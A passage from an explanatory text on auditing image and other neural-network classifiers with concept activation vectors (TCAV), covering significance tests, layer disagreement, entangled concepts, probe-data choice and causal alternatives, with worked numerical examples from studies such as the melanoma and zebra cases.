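Any two groups of images produce a CAV, even if both groups are random. The CAV also changes with the examples chosen. Another set of photographs without rulers might give the CAV (0.28, 0.96), which is about 21 degrees from the first. The sensitivities in the table would become −0.40, 1.24, 0.40 and −0.05, and the score would fall from 0.75 to 0.5.

Kim and colleagues therefore train many CAVs for the same concept, typically 500, each with a different random set, and calculate a TCAV score for each. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average differs from 0.5. For n scores with average m and standard deviation s, the test statistic is

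t = (m − 0.5) / (s/√n).

Ten runs with an average of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.12 give t = 5.5, and chance alone would produce a t value this far from zero less than once in 1,000 tests. The test is two-sided because a score that stays near 0.2 is also a finding, since it means that the concept consistently lowers the score of the class.

An auditor who tests many concepts will find some "significant" ones by chance. With 20 irrelevant concepts and a threshold of p < 0.05, about one would pass on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Kim and colleagues divided by two. In *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on TCAV, Li divides by the number of concepts. Each concept should count as a separate test at each layer, so three concepts at four layers make 12 tests and lower the threshold to about 0.004.

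The test removed a misleading result in the original work. At one layer of an image network, the concept "dotted" had a high score for the class "zebra" but failed the test. In every layer where the CAVs passed, "striped" was the most important concept for zebras.

Comparing the average with 0.5 can be too lenient, because random CAVs often score far from 0.5. Photographs of the same class tend to have similar gradients, so a random direction that raises the logit for one of them may raise it for most. Li describes an alternative in which the auditor also trains CAVs that treat one random set as the "concept" and another as its opposite, then compares the real concept's scores with those of these random CAVs.

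Suppose ten random CAVs have an average score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.35. A t-test comparing them with the ten "ruler" scores gives t = 1.8 and a p-value of about 0.10, so "ruler" now fails, though it easily passed when compared with a fixed 0.5. The t-test also assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed, and scores clustered at 0 and 1 clearly aren't. Li advises checking this assumption and, if it doesn't hold, using a test that doesn't require it.

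Random CAVs can also be part of the score itself. *Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how learners interact with videos, defines the score as the share of examples on which the model is more sensitive to the concept than to a random concept. The researchers repeated the procedure 25 times for their significance test.

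A result can be statistically significant even when the average score is barely above 0.5. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.12, for example, an average score of 0.52 gives t = 3.7, which is highly significant. The auditor should therefore report the average score and its spread as well as the p-value. All the runs also share the same concept images, so the test covers only the variation from the random sets. It would not reveal, for example, that all 120 ruler photographs came from one clinic.

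### Comparing related concepts

Concepts such as brown hair and black hair produce CAVs that point in similar directions, because their images have much in common. To distinguish such concepts, Kim and colleagues use a relative CAV, which they get by training the linear classifier to separate examples of one concept from examples of the other. With more than two concepts, they train a classifier to separate each one from the rest. The CAV for "striped", for example, comes from separating striped textures from a mixture of dotted and meshed ones. Many of the experiments in their paper use relative CAVs.

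A high relative score is easy to misread, since moving towards concept C and away from concept D may raise the logit because C raises it or because D lowers it. For example, if an auditor tested "ruler" against "coloured patch" on the network of Rieger and colleagues that associated patches with benign lesions, the score for "malignant" could be close to 1 even if rulers had no effect on its output. The auditor can separate the two effects by also testing each concept against plain photographs of lesions.

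### The original evidence

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. They trained four networks on versions with different amounts of noise in the captions. With no noise, every picture of a cab contained the word "cab". At 30 per cent noise, each picture had a 30 per cent chance of having a random word such as "rabbit" instead. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

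They estimated which cue each network used by testing it on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have learned to use the picture. They then calculated TCAV scores for an "image" concept, defined by pictures of the class, and for a "caption" concept, defined by captions with all the pixels around them shuffled. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the score for the image concept was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became noisier, and the score for the image concept rose too.

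The match is good evidence that TCAV can follow a real difference between models. But the known answer is only approximate, as Kim and colleagues say. A network that had learned both cues would do well on pictures without captions, even if it relied mainly on the caption whenever there was one. The experiment also used only four networks and a cue that is very easy to isolate, since it is much simpler to collect examples of a word at the bottom of a picture than of "irregular border" or "female".

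Kim and colleagues used two of the four networks, with 0 and 100 per cent noise, to test whether people could get the same information from saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the most influential pixels. They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of map. In each task, they saw four pictures with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. Participants identified the more important cue 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

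This result is evidence against using saliency maps to answer such questions. It isn't evidence that people understand TCAV better, because the participants never saw a TCAV score. A fair comparison would give one group the maps and another group the scores.

### Findings on networks in use

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to the widely used image networks GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Some results were predictable, such as "red" mattering for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. For dumbbells, "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested, which fits an earlier finding that an image of a dumbbell generated by a network included the arm holding it.

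Other results suggested bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the class "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to one particular race, as other researchers had already suspected. The networks' training labels included neither gender nor race, so the lack of a gender label doesn't guarantee that a model makes no use of gender.

The concepts these networks actually used were not known independently, so the findings are less certain than those of the caption experiment. The photographs that define "female" also differ from others in clothing, hair and background, and a CAV can reflect any of these differences. The results give an auditor reason to investigate a bias, much as an anchor that includes race does. To confirm it, the auditor could compare the network's error rates on photographs of men and women in aprons.

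In the medical test, the model graded photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina and can cause blindness. Grades ran from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs doctors use for that level and a low score to an irrelevant one. For level 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher level. This is consistent with the model's errors, since it often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1.

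The case shows how a concept score can help an expert form a hypothesis about a model's errors. Kim and colleagues did not reduce the model's sensitivity to aneurysms and check whether the errors became rarer, so the hypothesis remains untested. It also rests on one doctor's opinion.

In an appendix, Kim and colleagues describe a small experiment on adversarial examples. They used one step of the fast gradient sign method to make a network classify a noise image as a zebra with 100 per cent confidence, and an altered photograph of something else as a zebra with 99 per cent. For both kinds of image, the pattern of TCAV scores across concepts differed from that of real zebra images. The researchers suggested that an unusual pattern could help detect adversarial examples, but doubted that this would be a sufficient defence.

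That doubt was justified, because the attack was the weakest in common use and wasn't designed to imitate a zebra's concept scores. An attacker could try to imitate them by matching a layer's activations to those of a real zebra, much as Tramèr and colleagues matched logits. TCAV also gives one score for a set of images, so the alarm would need a batch of similar attacks before it could compare scores.

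### Transformers, language models and tables

TCAV requires only a layer with activations and an output with a gradient, so it can be used on models other than the image networks Kim and colleagues designed it for. Like PGD, it doesn't work on decision trees.

Many recent models are transformers, which split an input into pieces called tokens and keep a separate list of activations for each. In a vision transformer, a token is a small square of the picture. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others, and a classification token collects the information for the final answer. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, calculate a sensitivity for each token, multiply it by the classification token's attention weight for that token, and average the results.

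Weighting the average by attention can reverse its sign. Suppose a picture has three tokens with sensitivities of 0.5, −0.2 and −0.4. Their plain average is negative. If the classification token gives them attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the products are 0.35, −0.04 and −0.04, so the weighted average is positive. Eggen and colleagues argue that the weighting reflects how information flows through the model, but they accept that attention weights don't directly determine the output and that neither version of the score can be called the true one.

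Their experiment is a useful template for an audit. They compared 120 images of each concept with 120 drawn at random from the other concepts. They trained 50 relative CAVs per concept, measured the scores on 200 images of each class at every layer, and tested whether the average differed from 0.5. In most cases the concept that best fitted the class dominated in the deeper layers. However, "Siberian husky" had low scores for the class "dog sled", although Kim and colleagues had found it important for that class in their networks. The two models may differ. Eggen and colleagues think it possible that the CAV represents something else that goes with pictures of huskies, or that the concept, as the CAV represents it, isn't enough for the classification.

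For text, the auditor needs example words or passages instead of pictures. The Captum software library's tutorial *TCAV NLP* defines a "positive adjective" concept with words such as "amazing" and "great". PAIR's *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV* explains how to run the test in a visual tool, where the user selects a slice of the data as the concept and, for a relative CAV, a second slice as its opposite. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) tested the concepts "insult", "obscene" and "neutral" on models that detect toxic comments.

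*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) covers the widest range of models. It calculates CAVs for several image networks, a vision transformer, a network that predicts income from a table, two language models (BERT and SmolLM2) and two models that combine pictures and text (CLIP and LLaVA). CLIP has no fixed classes, so Wenkmann and Garreau replaced the class logit with the model's measure of how well a picture matches the phrase "a photo of a zebra". They studied how much CAVs and scores vary between runs, so their experiments show that TCAV can run on all these models, but not that its results are correct.

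In the income network, the concepts "male" and "female" came from the column for sex. An auditor can test such a concept more directly by changing the values in that column, as with race in the model of repeat arrests. TCAV is more useful for tables when the concept has no column, such as "seasonal worker", and the auditor can find records that illustrate it. Kim and colleagues include an example on non-image data in their software package, but Li describes applications to text and tables as relatively limited.

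### Choosing the number of examples and runs

There is no fixed minimum number of concept images. Kim and colleagues used only 30 per concept for dumbbells, Li recommends more than 50, and Captum's *TCAV Image* uses 120 for each texture. Abstract concepts need more examples than simple ones, because the examples must vary in everything except the concept. For "ruler", the auditor should include images with different makes of ruler, ruler positions, skin tones and cameras.

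These works use from 10 runs (Li's minimum) to 500 (Kim and colleagues), with 30 in *E-TCAV* and 50 in the transformer study. When random images are limited, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing them among several smaller runs, because a larger random set makes the CAV more stable but often leaves the score just as variable. With 2,000 images, that could mean 20 runs of 100. Schnoor and colleagues instead recommend using every image for a single CAV, but they pair this with their graded votes, which handle borderline cases differently. An auditor who uses the standard score should follow Wenkmann and Garreau, and needs several runs for the t-test anyway.

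The auditor also has to choose how to calculate the CAV. The simplest method takes the average activations of the examples with the concept and subtracts the average of those without it. If the averages are (2.2, 2.6) with a ruler and (1.6, 1.8) without, the difference is (0.6, 0.8). Wenkmann and Garreau found that this method gave the most stable CAVs for a given amount of computing time, and they cite a measurement in which it was about 46 times as fast as the usual methods on average. Aslam and colleagues recommend a formula called SignalCAV, which reduces to the same subtraction when each example is labeled only as having the concept or not. They report that scores varied much less with SignalCAV than with a support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier.

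### Choosing a layer and checking the CAV

Researchers usually pick one of the deeper layers, but *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that the best choice depends on the concept and the network, and that shallower layers represent some concepts better. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers could recognise colours from the activations of any layer, but recognised objects and people more accurately in deeper layers. An auditor should choose several layers in advance and report the scores for all of them, because scores can conflict between layers.

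The last layer before the logits needs special care because, in many image networks, the remaining step is linear, so the gradient is the same for every input. If the malignant logit is 2a₁ − a₂ + 1, every photograph has the gradient (2, −1) and a sensitivity of 0.4 to the CAV (0.6, 0.8), and the TCAV score is 1. Aslam and colleagues prove that, at such a layer, a single CAV can only give a score of 0 or 1. An average of 0.9 over 30 CAVs then means that 27 of them gave a score of 1. The average measures only how well the CAVs agree, not the share of photographs with positive sensitivity.

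Before interpreting any score, the auditor should check whether the linear classifier recognises the concept in images it wasn't trained on. High accuracy on the training images is no evidence of this, because with 100,352 activations and 240 photographs the classifier can separate almost any two groups perfectly. Kim and colleagues used a held-out test set one third the size of the training set, which here means 180 photographs for training and 60 for testing. An accuracy of 85 per cent on 60 photographs has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The two groups should also be about the same size, so that always giving the more common answer doesn't produce a high accuracy.

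If the accuracy is close to 50 per cent, the CAV doesn't represent the concept and its TCAV score has no meaning. The layer may still contain the concept in a form that no linear classifier can find, so the auditor can't conclude that the model ignores it. High accuracy shows only that the layer contains information that separates the two groups. The auditor needs the sensitivities to judge whether the model uses that information for its prediction.

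Accuracy also can't show which difference between the groups the linear classifier has found. To find out, Kim and colleagues sort other images by how closely their activations align with the CAV, and look at both ends of the list. When they sorted pictures of stripes by the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the CAV had captured suits and ties. If an auditor sorts new lesion photographs by the "ruler" CAV and the top of the list contains pen marks and air bubbles as well as rulers, the concept needs a better set of examples.

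## What can make a concept score misleading

TCAV scores can give a false picture of a model even when the CAV recognises its concept in new images and the scores differ significantly from chance. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied three reasons for this: scores can conflict between layers, a CAV can encode a second concept, and it can encode its concept in only one part of the image. They also reviewed papers that use CAVs in medical imaging and computer vision, and found that almost none had checked for any of these problems.

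For their experiments they built Elements, a synthetic dataset in which they knew what each class depended on. Each picture contains four objects, each with a shape, a colour and a texture. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares", so a network can reach near-perfect accuracy only by responding to the right concepts.

### Layers that disagree

For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. Poor CAVs can't explain this, because the linear classifiers for shapes were more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer tested. The result also depended on the layer in ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Stripes appeared to raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" when tested at a late layer, but to have no effect on them when tested at earlier layers.

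CAVs from two layers rarely have the same effect on the model, because the computation between the layers isn't linear. Many networks turn negative activations into zero between layers. Suppose a step along the first layer's CAV raises one activation by 1. The next layer receives 1 more if the activation was 2, 0.5 more if it was −0.5, and nothing more if it was −3. No single step in the later layer matches all three changes. Nicolson and colleagues prove that an exact match for every input is possible only if the function between the layers is the sum of a linear and a periodic function, which is unlikely in a real network.

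Images generated to align strongly with the CAV for "car" showed box-like shapes at early layers and recognisable sections of cars at later ones, so concept scores from two layers may reflect different parts of the same concept.

To measure how often layers disagree, they count the layers, m out of L, in which the TCAV score is higher than the average score of random CAVs:

consistency = |2 × (m/L − 0.5)|

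The result is 1 if all layers fall on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5. If a coin toss decided the side for each layer, the average would be about 0.27.

The mean was 0.841 for 690 pairs of concept and class in Elements, and 0.868 for 96 pairs in ResNet-50 with ordinary photographs from ImageNet, so most conclusions didn't depend much on the layer. But the value was 0.5 or lower for 23 per cent of the pairs in Elements and 14 per cent of those in ImageNet. For these pairs, at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite result to the rest, and an auditor who tested only one layer could easily have reported the minority result.

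In this measure, a TCAV score just below the random average counts as much as one far below it, so the auditor should also publish the score for each layer. If some layers score far above the average and others far below it, the result for that concept is inconclusive.

### Entangled concepts

Nicolson and colleagues trained three networks on different versions of Elements to study entanglement. In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red, though triangles could also have other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. They compared the CAVs using cosine similarity,

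cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The "red" and "triangle" CAVs had no positive similarity in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for "red" trained with different random images.

They then measured TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second, "red" also had a high score, although colour has no bearing on the class. This network made no errors on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so the researchers thought it was unlikely to be using red.

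A concept can get a high TCAV score even if the class logit doesn't respond to it. Suppose the directions for "red" and "triangle" are at right angles, and the CAV labelled "red" is 0.8 of the first plus 0.6 of the second. If the logit doesn't change with red but rises by 2 for each unit towards "triangle", its sensitivity to the CAV is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If the sensitivity is the same for every image in the class, the TCAV score for "red" is 1.

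The perfect accuracy shows that the network didn't need red, but red may still have affected its output. In the second version of the data, a red object was always a triangle, so the network could have raised the logit slightly for red objects without making a mistake. Recolouring the triangles and measuring the logit would show whether red had an effect.

Concepts that exclude each other cause a similar problem. In Elements, the CAV for "red" pointed away from "blue" and "green", so a high score for red can mean that blue and green lower the logit. In ImageNet, the CAV for "sidewalk" was close to the one for "hedge", and many of the hedge photographs showed a hedge beside a path or road.

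An auditor can look for entanglement by calculating the similarity between every pair of CAVs and comparing the results with what an expert expects. If the CAVs for "ruler" and "pen mark" are unexpectedly similar, the probe set needs photographs of rulers without pen marks and of pen marks without rulers. New examples won't help if the network represents both concepts with nearly the same direction, as the third network did with "red" and "triangle".

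### Concepts tied to one part of the picture

An image layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels gives a CAV with 512 numbers for each position. Its spatial norm at row i and column j is the length of that list,

s_ij = √(Σ_d v_ijd²),

where d runs over the channels. The 196 norms form a map of the positions that contribute to the score. Take a layer with just two positions and two channels, and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) on the left and (0, 0) on the right. The norms are 1 and 0, so the gradient on the right adds nothing to the sensitivity, however large it is. If all the rulers in a probe set lie along the lower edge of the photograph, the TCAV score may measure only the response to rulers in that position.

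Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs on probe sets in which the concept appeared only on the left or only on the right, and the CAVs' maps showed the same bias. A single CAV's map can also look uneven by chance, so they averaged the maps of 30 CAVs. For ordinary probe sets, the unevenness then disappeared.

A dependence on position can also be a real property of the model. For a network trained on classes such as "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for "stripes on the left" had a high score, while the one for "stripes on the right" often scored no differently from random CAVs. An auditor could similarly use separate CAVs to check whether a skin-lesion classifier responds differently to rulers above and below the lesion. To measure the effect of rulers regardless of position, the auditor can flip and rotate the photographs in the probe set. In a preliminary test on a vision transformer,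 a type of model for which the maps don't work, scores also varied with position, but less than in ResNet-50.

### A melanoma classifier

Yan and colleagues (2023) used CAVs from a single layer to study skin-cancer diagnosis. Their dataset isn't public, so Nicolson and colleagues built a similar case to show what further checks could reveal. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma in the ISIC 2019 images, and it reached an AUC of 0.91 on validation images. For the probe set they used derm7pt, a collection in which experts have labelled 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks. They also labelled three concepts themselves that aren't medical signs: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. They used 70 images per concept and trained 30 CAVs for each.

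The linear classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate when the negative examples were random images, and guessing would give 50 per cent. When the researchers instead used images in which the experts had marked the feature as absent, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent, still well below the 80 to 90 per cent for rulers, dark corners and dark borders.

The TCAV scores nevertheless looked convincing. For many clinical concepts they were consistent across layers, and irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. The two kinds of negative example gave similar scores despite the difference in accuracy. From these scores alone, someone could have reported that the model relies on the same signs as doctors.

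The similarities between CAVs were evidence against this. "Regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" have opposite meanings, so their CAVs should point away from each other. When the "absent" images were the negatives, the two had a similarity of 0.11, while "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of zero or less with every other concept. A similarity of 0.11 is small (the vectors are about 84 degrees apart), but the concept most similar to "regular vascular structures" should not have been its opposite. Other pairs of opposites often showed the same pattern, which disappeared when the negatives were random images.

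The researchers suspect that the shared negative examples caused it. Suppose the average activations are (0, 0) for lesions without visible vessels, (2, 1) for regular vessels and (2, −1) for irregular ones. Subtracting the first average from each of the others gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a similarity of 0.6 because both mostly reflect the presence of vessels. An auditor interested in regularity could train a relative CAV on regular against irregular vessels, which in this example would be (0, 1) and leave out the presence of vessels.

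Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could produce meaningful scores. The classifiers trained with random negatives were inaccurate, and the CAVs from the "absent" negatives didn't match their labels. Neither the significance test nor the agreement between layers had revealed these problems.

The CAVs for the other three concepts were more accurate, but the results were still weak. The map for dark corners was strongest in the corners, as expected, but the map for dark borders was strong only at the top. Randomly flipping the probe images improved accuracy and made the scores significant at more layers, though the map for dark borders hardly changed. There was slight evidence that the model responds to dark corners. For rulers, the scores suggested a positive influence on melanoma predictions at one layer and a negative influence at a later one, although the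 accuracies of the two layers' CAVs differed by less than 1 per cent. The researchers drew no conclusion about rulers.

The later layer was the last one before the logits, where a single CAV can score only 0 or 1, so the researchers left it out of their ImageNet experiments. Its ruler score is an average of 0s and 1s, while the earlier layer's score can also average values in between. This difference may explain part of the conflict between the two scores.

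### The choice of probe data

The melanoma case is an example of a wider problem. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that different probe datasets lead to very different explanations of the same model, and that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. If a network recognises melanoma well but its activations barely distinguish irregular streaks from other features, it probably doesn't identify melanomas by their streaks.

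Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. In the melanoma case, this rule would have excluded most of the clinical concepts and kept the rulers, so the auditor could have tested for shortcuts but not for sound medical reasons. They also found that explanations with more than 32 concepts are much less useful to people. For an important claim, an auditor can build a second probe set from another clinic's photographs and repeat the test. If the two scores differ, the auditor should report both and limit the claim to the kinds of photograph tested.

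### Random examples on a fixed budget

The random images used as negative examples also introduce error. Wenkmann and Garreau prove, under mild assumptions, that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Using ten times as many examples therefore cuts the typical error to about a third. The variance of each input's sensitivity also falls in proportion to 1/N. Their experiments, with N between 10 and 300, agreed with the theory.

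In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, adding random examples made the CAVs more stable but left the variance of the TCAV score roughly constant, sometimes after an initial fall. They attribute this largely to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is close to zero. Suppose a photograph's sensitivity would be 0.1 with unlimited random examples, and its standard deviation across runs is 0.2 with 100 examples. Its sign is then wrong in about 31 per cent of runs with 100 examples, 16 per cent with 400 and 2 per cent with 1,600. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative however many examples the auditor adds. The sensitivities of borderline photographs may also change sign together. If this happens for a fifth of the class, the score might jump between 0.6 and 0.8 from one run to the next.

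Averaging separate runs does reduce the variance, since the mean of s independent runs has 1/s of the variance of a single run. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise dividing a limited stock of random images among several runs. But they advise putting all the images into one run when the CAV itself matters more than the score, for example when a developer wants to remove a concept from the model.

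Dividing the images can bias a score even when the score is stable. If the auditor divides the 1,600 images into 16 runs of 100, the borderline photograph counts as positive in 69 per cent of runs, while a single run with all 1,600 would count it as positive 98 per cent of the time. Small runs therefore tend to shift scores towards 0.5. Wenkmann and Garreau measured stability and don't claim to show which method is most accurate.

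### CAVs that point away from the concept

A CAV can also point in the wrong direction when the probe data are good. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, attribute this to the linear classifier, whose weights separate two groups but may not describe how the groups differ. Suppose a ruler raises the first of two activations by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so its true direction is (1, 0). Lighting varies between photographs and shifts both activations equally. The classifier can cancel out the lighting by subtracting the second activation from the first, which gives weights of (1, −1) and a CAV of (0.71, −0.71). If the malignant logit depends only on the second activation, its gradient is (0, 1). The true sensitivity to rulers is 0, but the CAV gives −0.71 for every photograph, and the resulting TCAV score of 0 wrongly suggests that rulers always lower the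 logit.

Pahde and colleagues propose a pattern-based CAV, which describes how the activations change with the concept:

v = cov(a, t) / var(t)

Here a stands for the activations, and t is +1 for images with the concept and −1 for the others. With these labels, the formula gives the direction of the difference between the two groups' average activations. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend this difference for its stability. In the ruler example, the lighting averages out and the result is (1, 0).

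One test of pattern-based CAVs used image pairs, made with and without a concept, to measure how the concept actually changed the activations. On all three datasets, the pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction of that change than the usual CAVs at all 13 layers tested. However, the usual CAVs were better at telling images with the concept from images without it. Accuracy on new images is still a necessary check, but a CAV with a worse direction can score higher on it.

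They also used synthetic pictures of birds in which a single part, such as the wings or the beak, defined each class and the other parts varied at random. A network had to use the defining part to classify the pictures correctly, so that part's TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. On two of three networks, the pattern-based CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible and the usual CAVs did not. On the third, every method did equally well. Extreme scores in either direction count as success in this test, and it includes no concept that the network ignores, so it can't show how often a method wrongly reports that a concept matters.

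In another test, they retrained melanoma classifiers to stop using sticking plasters in the photographs, with different CAVs representing the plaster. In one network, the plaster accounted for 51 per cent of the relevance that a heatmap method assigned to the image. Retraining with the pattern-based CAV cut this to 31 per cent, while the usual CAVs cut it to between 43 and 50 per cent. The benefit was slight in a second network and absent in a third.

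Pattern-based CAVs don't solve entanglement. Averaging cancels out lighting only if lighting varies the same way in photographs with and without rulers. If photographs with rulers also contain more pen marks, the difference between the averages includes the pen marks. Pahde and colleagues leave the separation of correlated concepts to future research.

### Regions instead of directions

Some concepts have no single direction in a layer. Suppose tigers lie near (1, 1) in a layer with two activations, zebras near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). No straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones, even though the four species form well-separated clusters. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) replaces the line with a curved boundary that can enclose several clusters. Its score, TCAR, is the share of a class's inputs whose activations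 lie inside the concept's region.

The curved boundaries recognised concepts in new examples more accurately than straight ones on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds, especially in the deeper layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared the scores with the share of each class that people had labelled as showing the concept. The correlation was 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeats, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds. For example, TCAV wrongly linked American crows with yellow wings.

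These correlations are good evidence that TCAR measures how often a concept is present in a class. TCAV is meant to measure whether the concept affects the prediction, so a weak correlation with presence isn't necessarily a fault. If 13 per cent of melanoma photographs contain a ruler, an accurate TCAR score is 0.13 whether the classifier relies on rulers or ignores them. TCAR can find concepts that a straight boundary misses, but it can't replace a test of whether they affect the prediction.

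### Concepts that a layer encodes but the model doesn't use

A linear classifier can find a concept in a layer's activations even if later layers ignore it. For example, a layer might have two activations, where the first perfectly separates photographs with and without rulers and the malignant logit depends only on the second. The "ruler" CAV is then (1, 0), and moving along it doesn't change the logit. A network can carry such information simply because earlier layers passed it on.

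Crabbé and van der Schaar's study of prostate cancer shows how easily the two can be confused. They trained a network on the records of 171,942 men to predict who would die of the disease. Doctors grade the cancer from 1 to 5. The network never received this grade, but classifiers could predict it from the last layer before the output with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy, and higher grades were associated with predicted deaths. Crabbé and van der Schaar concluded that the network had discovered the grading system for itself.

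However, doctors calculate the grade from two Gleason scores, and both scores were among the network's inputs. A layer that retains the scores therefore also contains the grade, whether or not the network groups patients as doctors do. Any model that had learned to associate high Gleason scores with death would predict death more often for patients with higher grades. To test the claim, a researcher could compare the network's predictions for patients with the same grade but different Gleason scores. If the network uses the doctors' grades, those predictions should be similar when the patients' other data match.

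### Changing the concept in the input

Adding a concept to an input may not raise the class score, even when the sensitivity along the concept's CAV is positive. TCAV estimates the CAV from other photographs, and adding the concept to this one may move the activations in a different direction. Suppose the concept is a ruler, its CAV is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient of the class logit is (1, 1), so the sensitivity is 1.4. If laying a ruler across the photograph changes the activations by (1, −2), the logit falls by about 1.

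Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of changing the concept directly:

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(x) is the model's probability for a class, E is the average over images, and "do" means adding or removing the concept while leaving everything else unchanged. Been Kim, who led the original work on TCAV, co-wrote the paper.

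In their simplest test, networks classified red and green bars as horizontal or vertical. The researchers varied how often each colour appeared with each class, then switched the colours in the test images and measured the change in the output. They did the same with an object pasted into pictures of bathrooms and showers, and used an image generator to change hair colour in photographs of men and women. The table shows the results for a weak and a strong link between concept and class.

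| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | Causal effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Colour of a bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Blonde hair | 60% and 40% | 0.05 (estimate) | 0.76 |
| Blonde hair | 99% and 1% | 0.52 (estimate) | 1.00 |

The first row shows the clearest failure, where TCAV gave colour a score of 0.76 even though the network did not use colour. The likely cause is entanglement. Colour was correlated with orientation in the data, so the CAV for colour could also encode orientation.

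The two columns aren't on the same scale, though. A causal effect measures the size of a change and is 0 for an irrelevant concept. A TCAV score is the fraction of inputs for which moving toward the concept raises the class score, so it should be near 0.5 for an irrelevant concept. Goyal and colleagues seem to treat a TCAV score of 0 as neutral, which exaggerates the gap, and they don't compare the scores with those of random CAVs. A score of 1.00 next to an effect of 0.58 isn't an error, but an auditor can't infer the size of an effect from a TCAV score, since concepts with effects between 0.00 and 0.13 had scores of 0.72 to 0.76.

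When nobody can edit the images directly, Goyal and colleagues train a generator to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept. For the bars, one version estimated effects of 0.02 and 0.59 where the true values were 0.00 and 0.58. Another version, which starts from real images, gave 0.30 instead of 0.58. The generator learns from the same biased data as the classifier, so it may add a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that changing the class itself has a large effect and that changing a meaningless label has none. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are badly wrong, though they could still be wrong if both checks pass.

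An auditor can test rulers without a generator, because a ruler is easy to paste into a photograph, as Winkler and colleagues did with their scale bars. The test also works without access to the model's activations or gradients. Its result applies only to the kind of ruler the auditor pasted in, since not every scale bar in that experiment affected the network. An "irregular border" is much harder to add convincingly, so TCAV may be the only practical test for such a concept. The average can also hide opposite effects. If a ruler raises the probability of "malignant" by 0.4 in half of the photographs and lowers it by 0.4 in the rest, the average causal effect is 0, so the auditor should report the distribution of the changes as well as their average.

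## Whether these checks find real faults

Researchers can test a check by planting a known fault in a model and counting how often someone using the check finds it. They also need a clean model as a control, because an auditor who calls every model faulty would otherwise get a perfect score. Suppose one model in ten relies on a spurious correlation, and a check flags 90 per cent of faulty models but also 60 per cent of clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 90 faulty ones and 540 clean ones, so only one flagged model in seven has the fault.

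The network also has to learn the planted shortcut, which it may not do. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes how to check this by running the same trained model on recordings with and without the planted sound. A difference in performance shows that the model learned to use the sound. If the model didn't learn to use it, a method that reports no shortcut is correct.

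The result also depends on what the auditor knows in advance. An auditor who suspects that the classifier relies on rulers can collect photographs of rulers and test for this, which is much easier than discovering the fault without a suspicion.

### Heatmaps and a planted background

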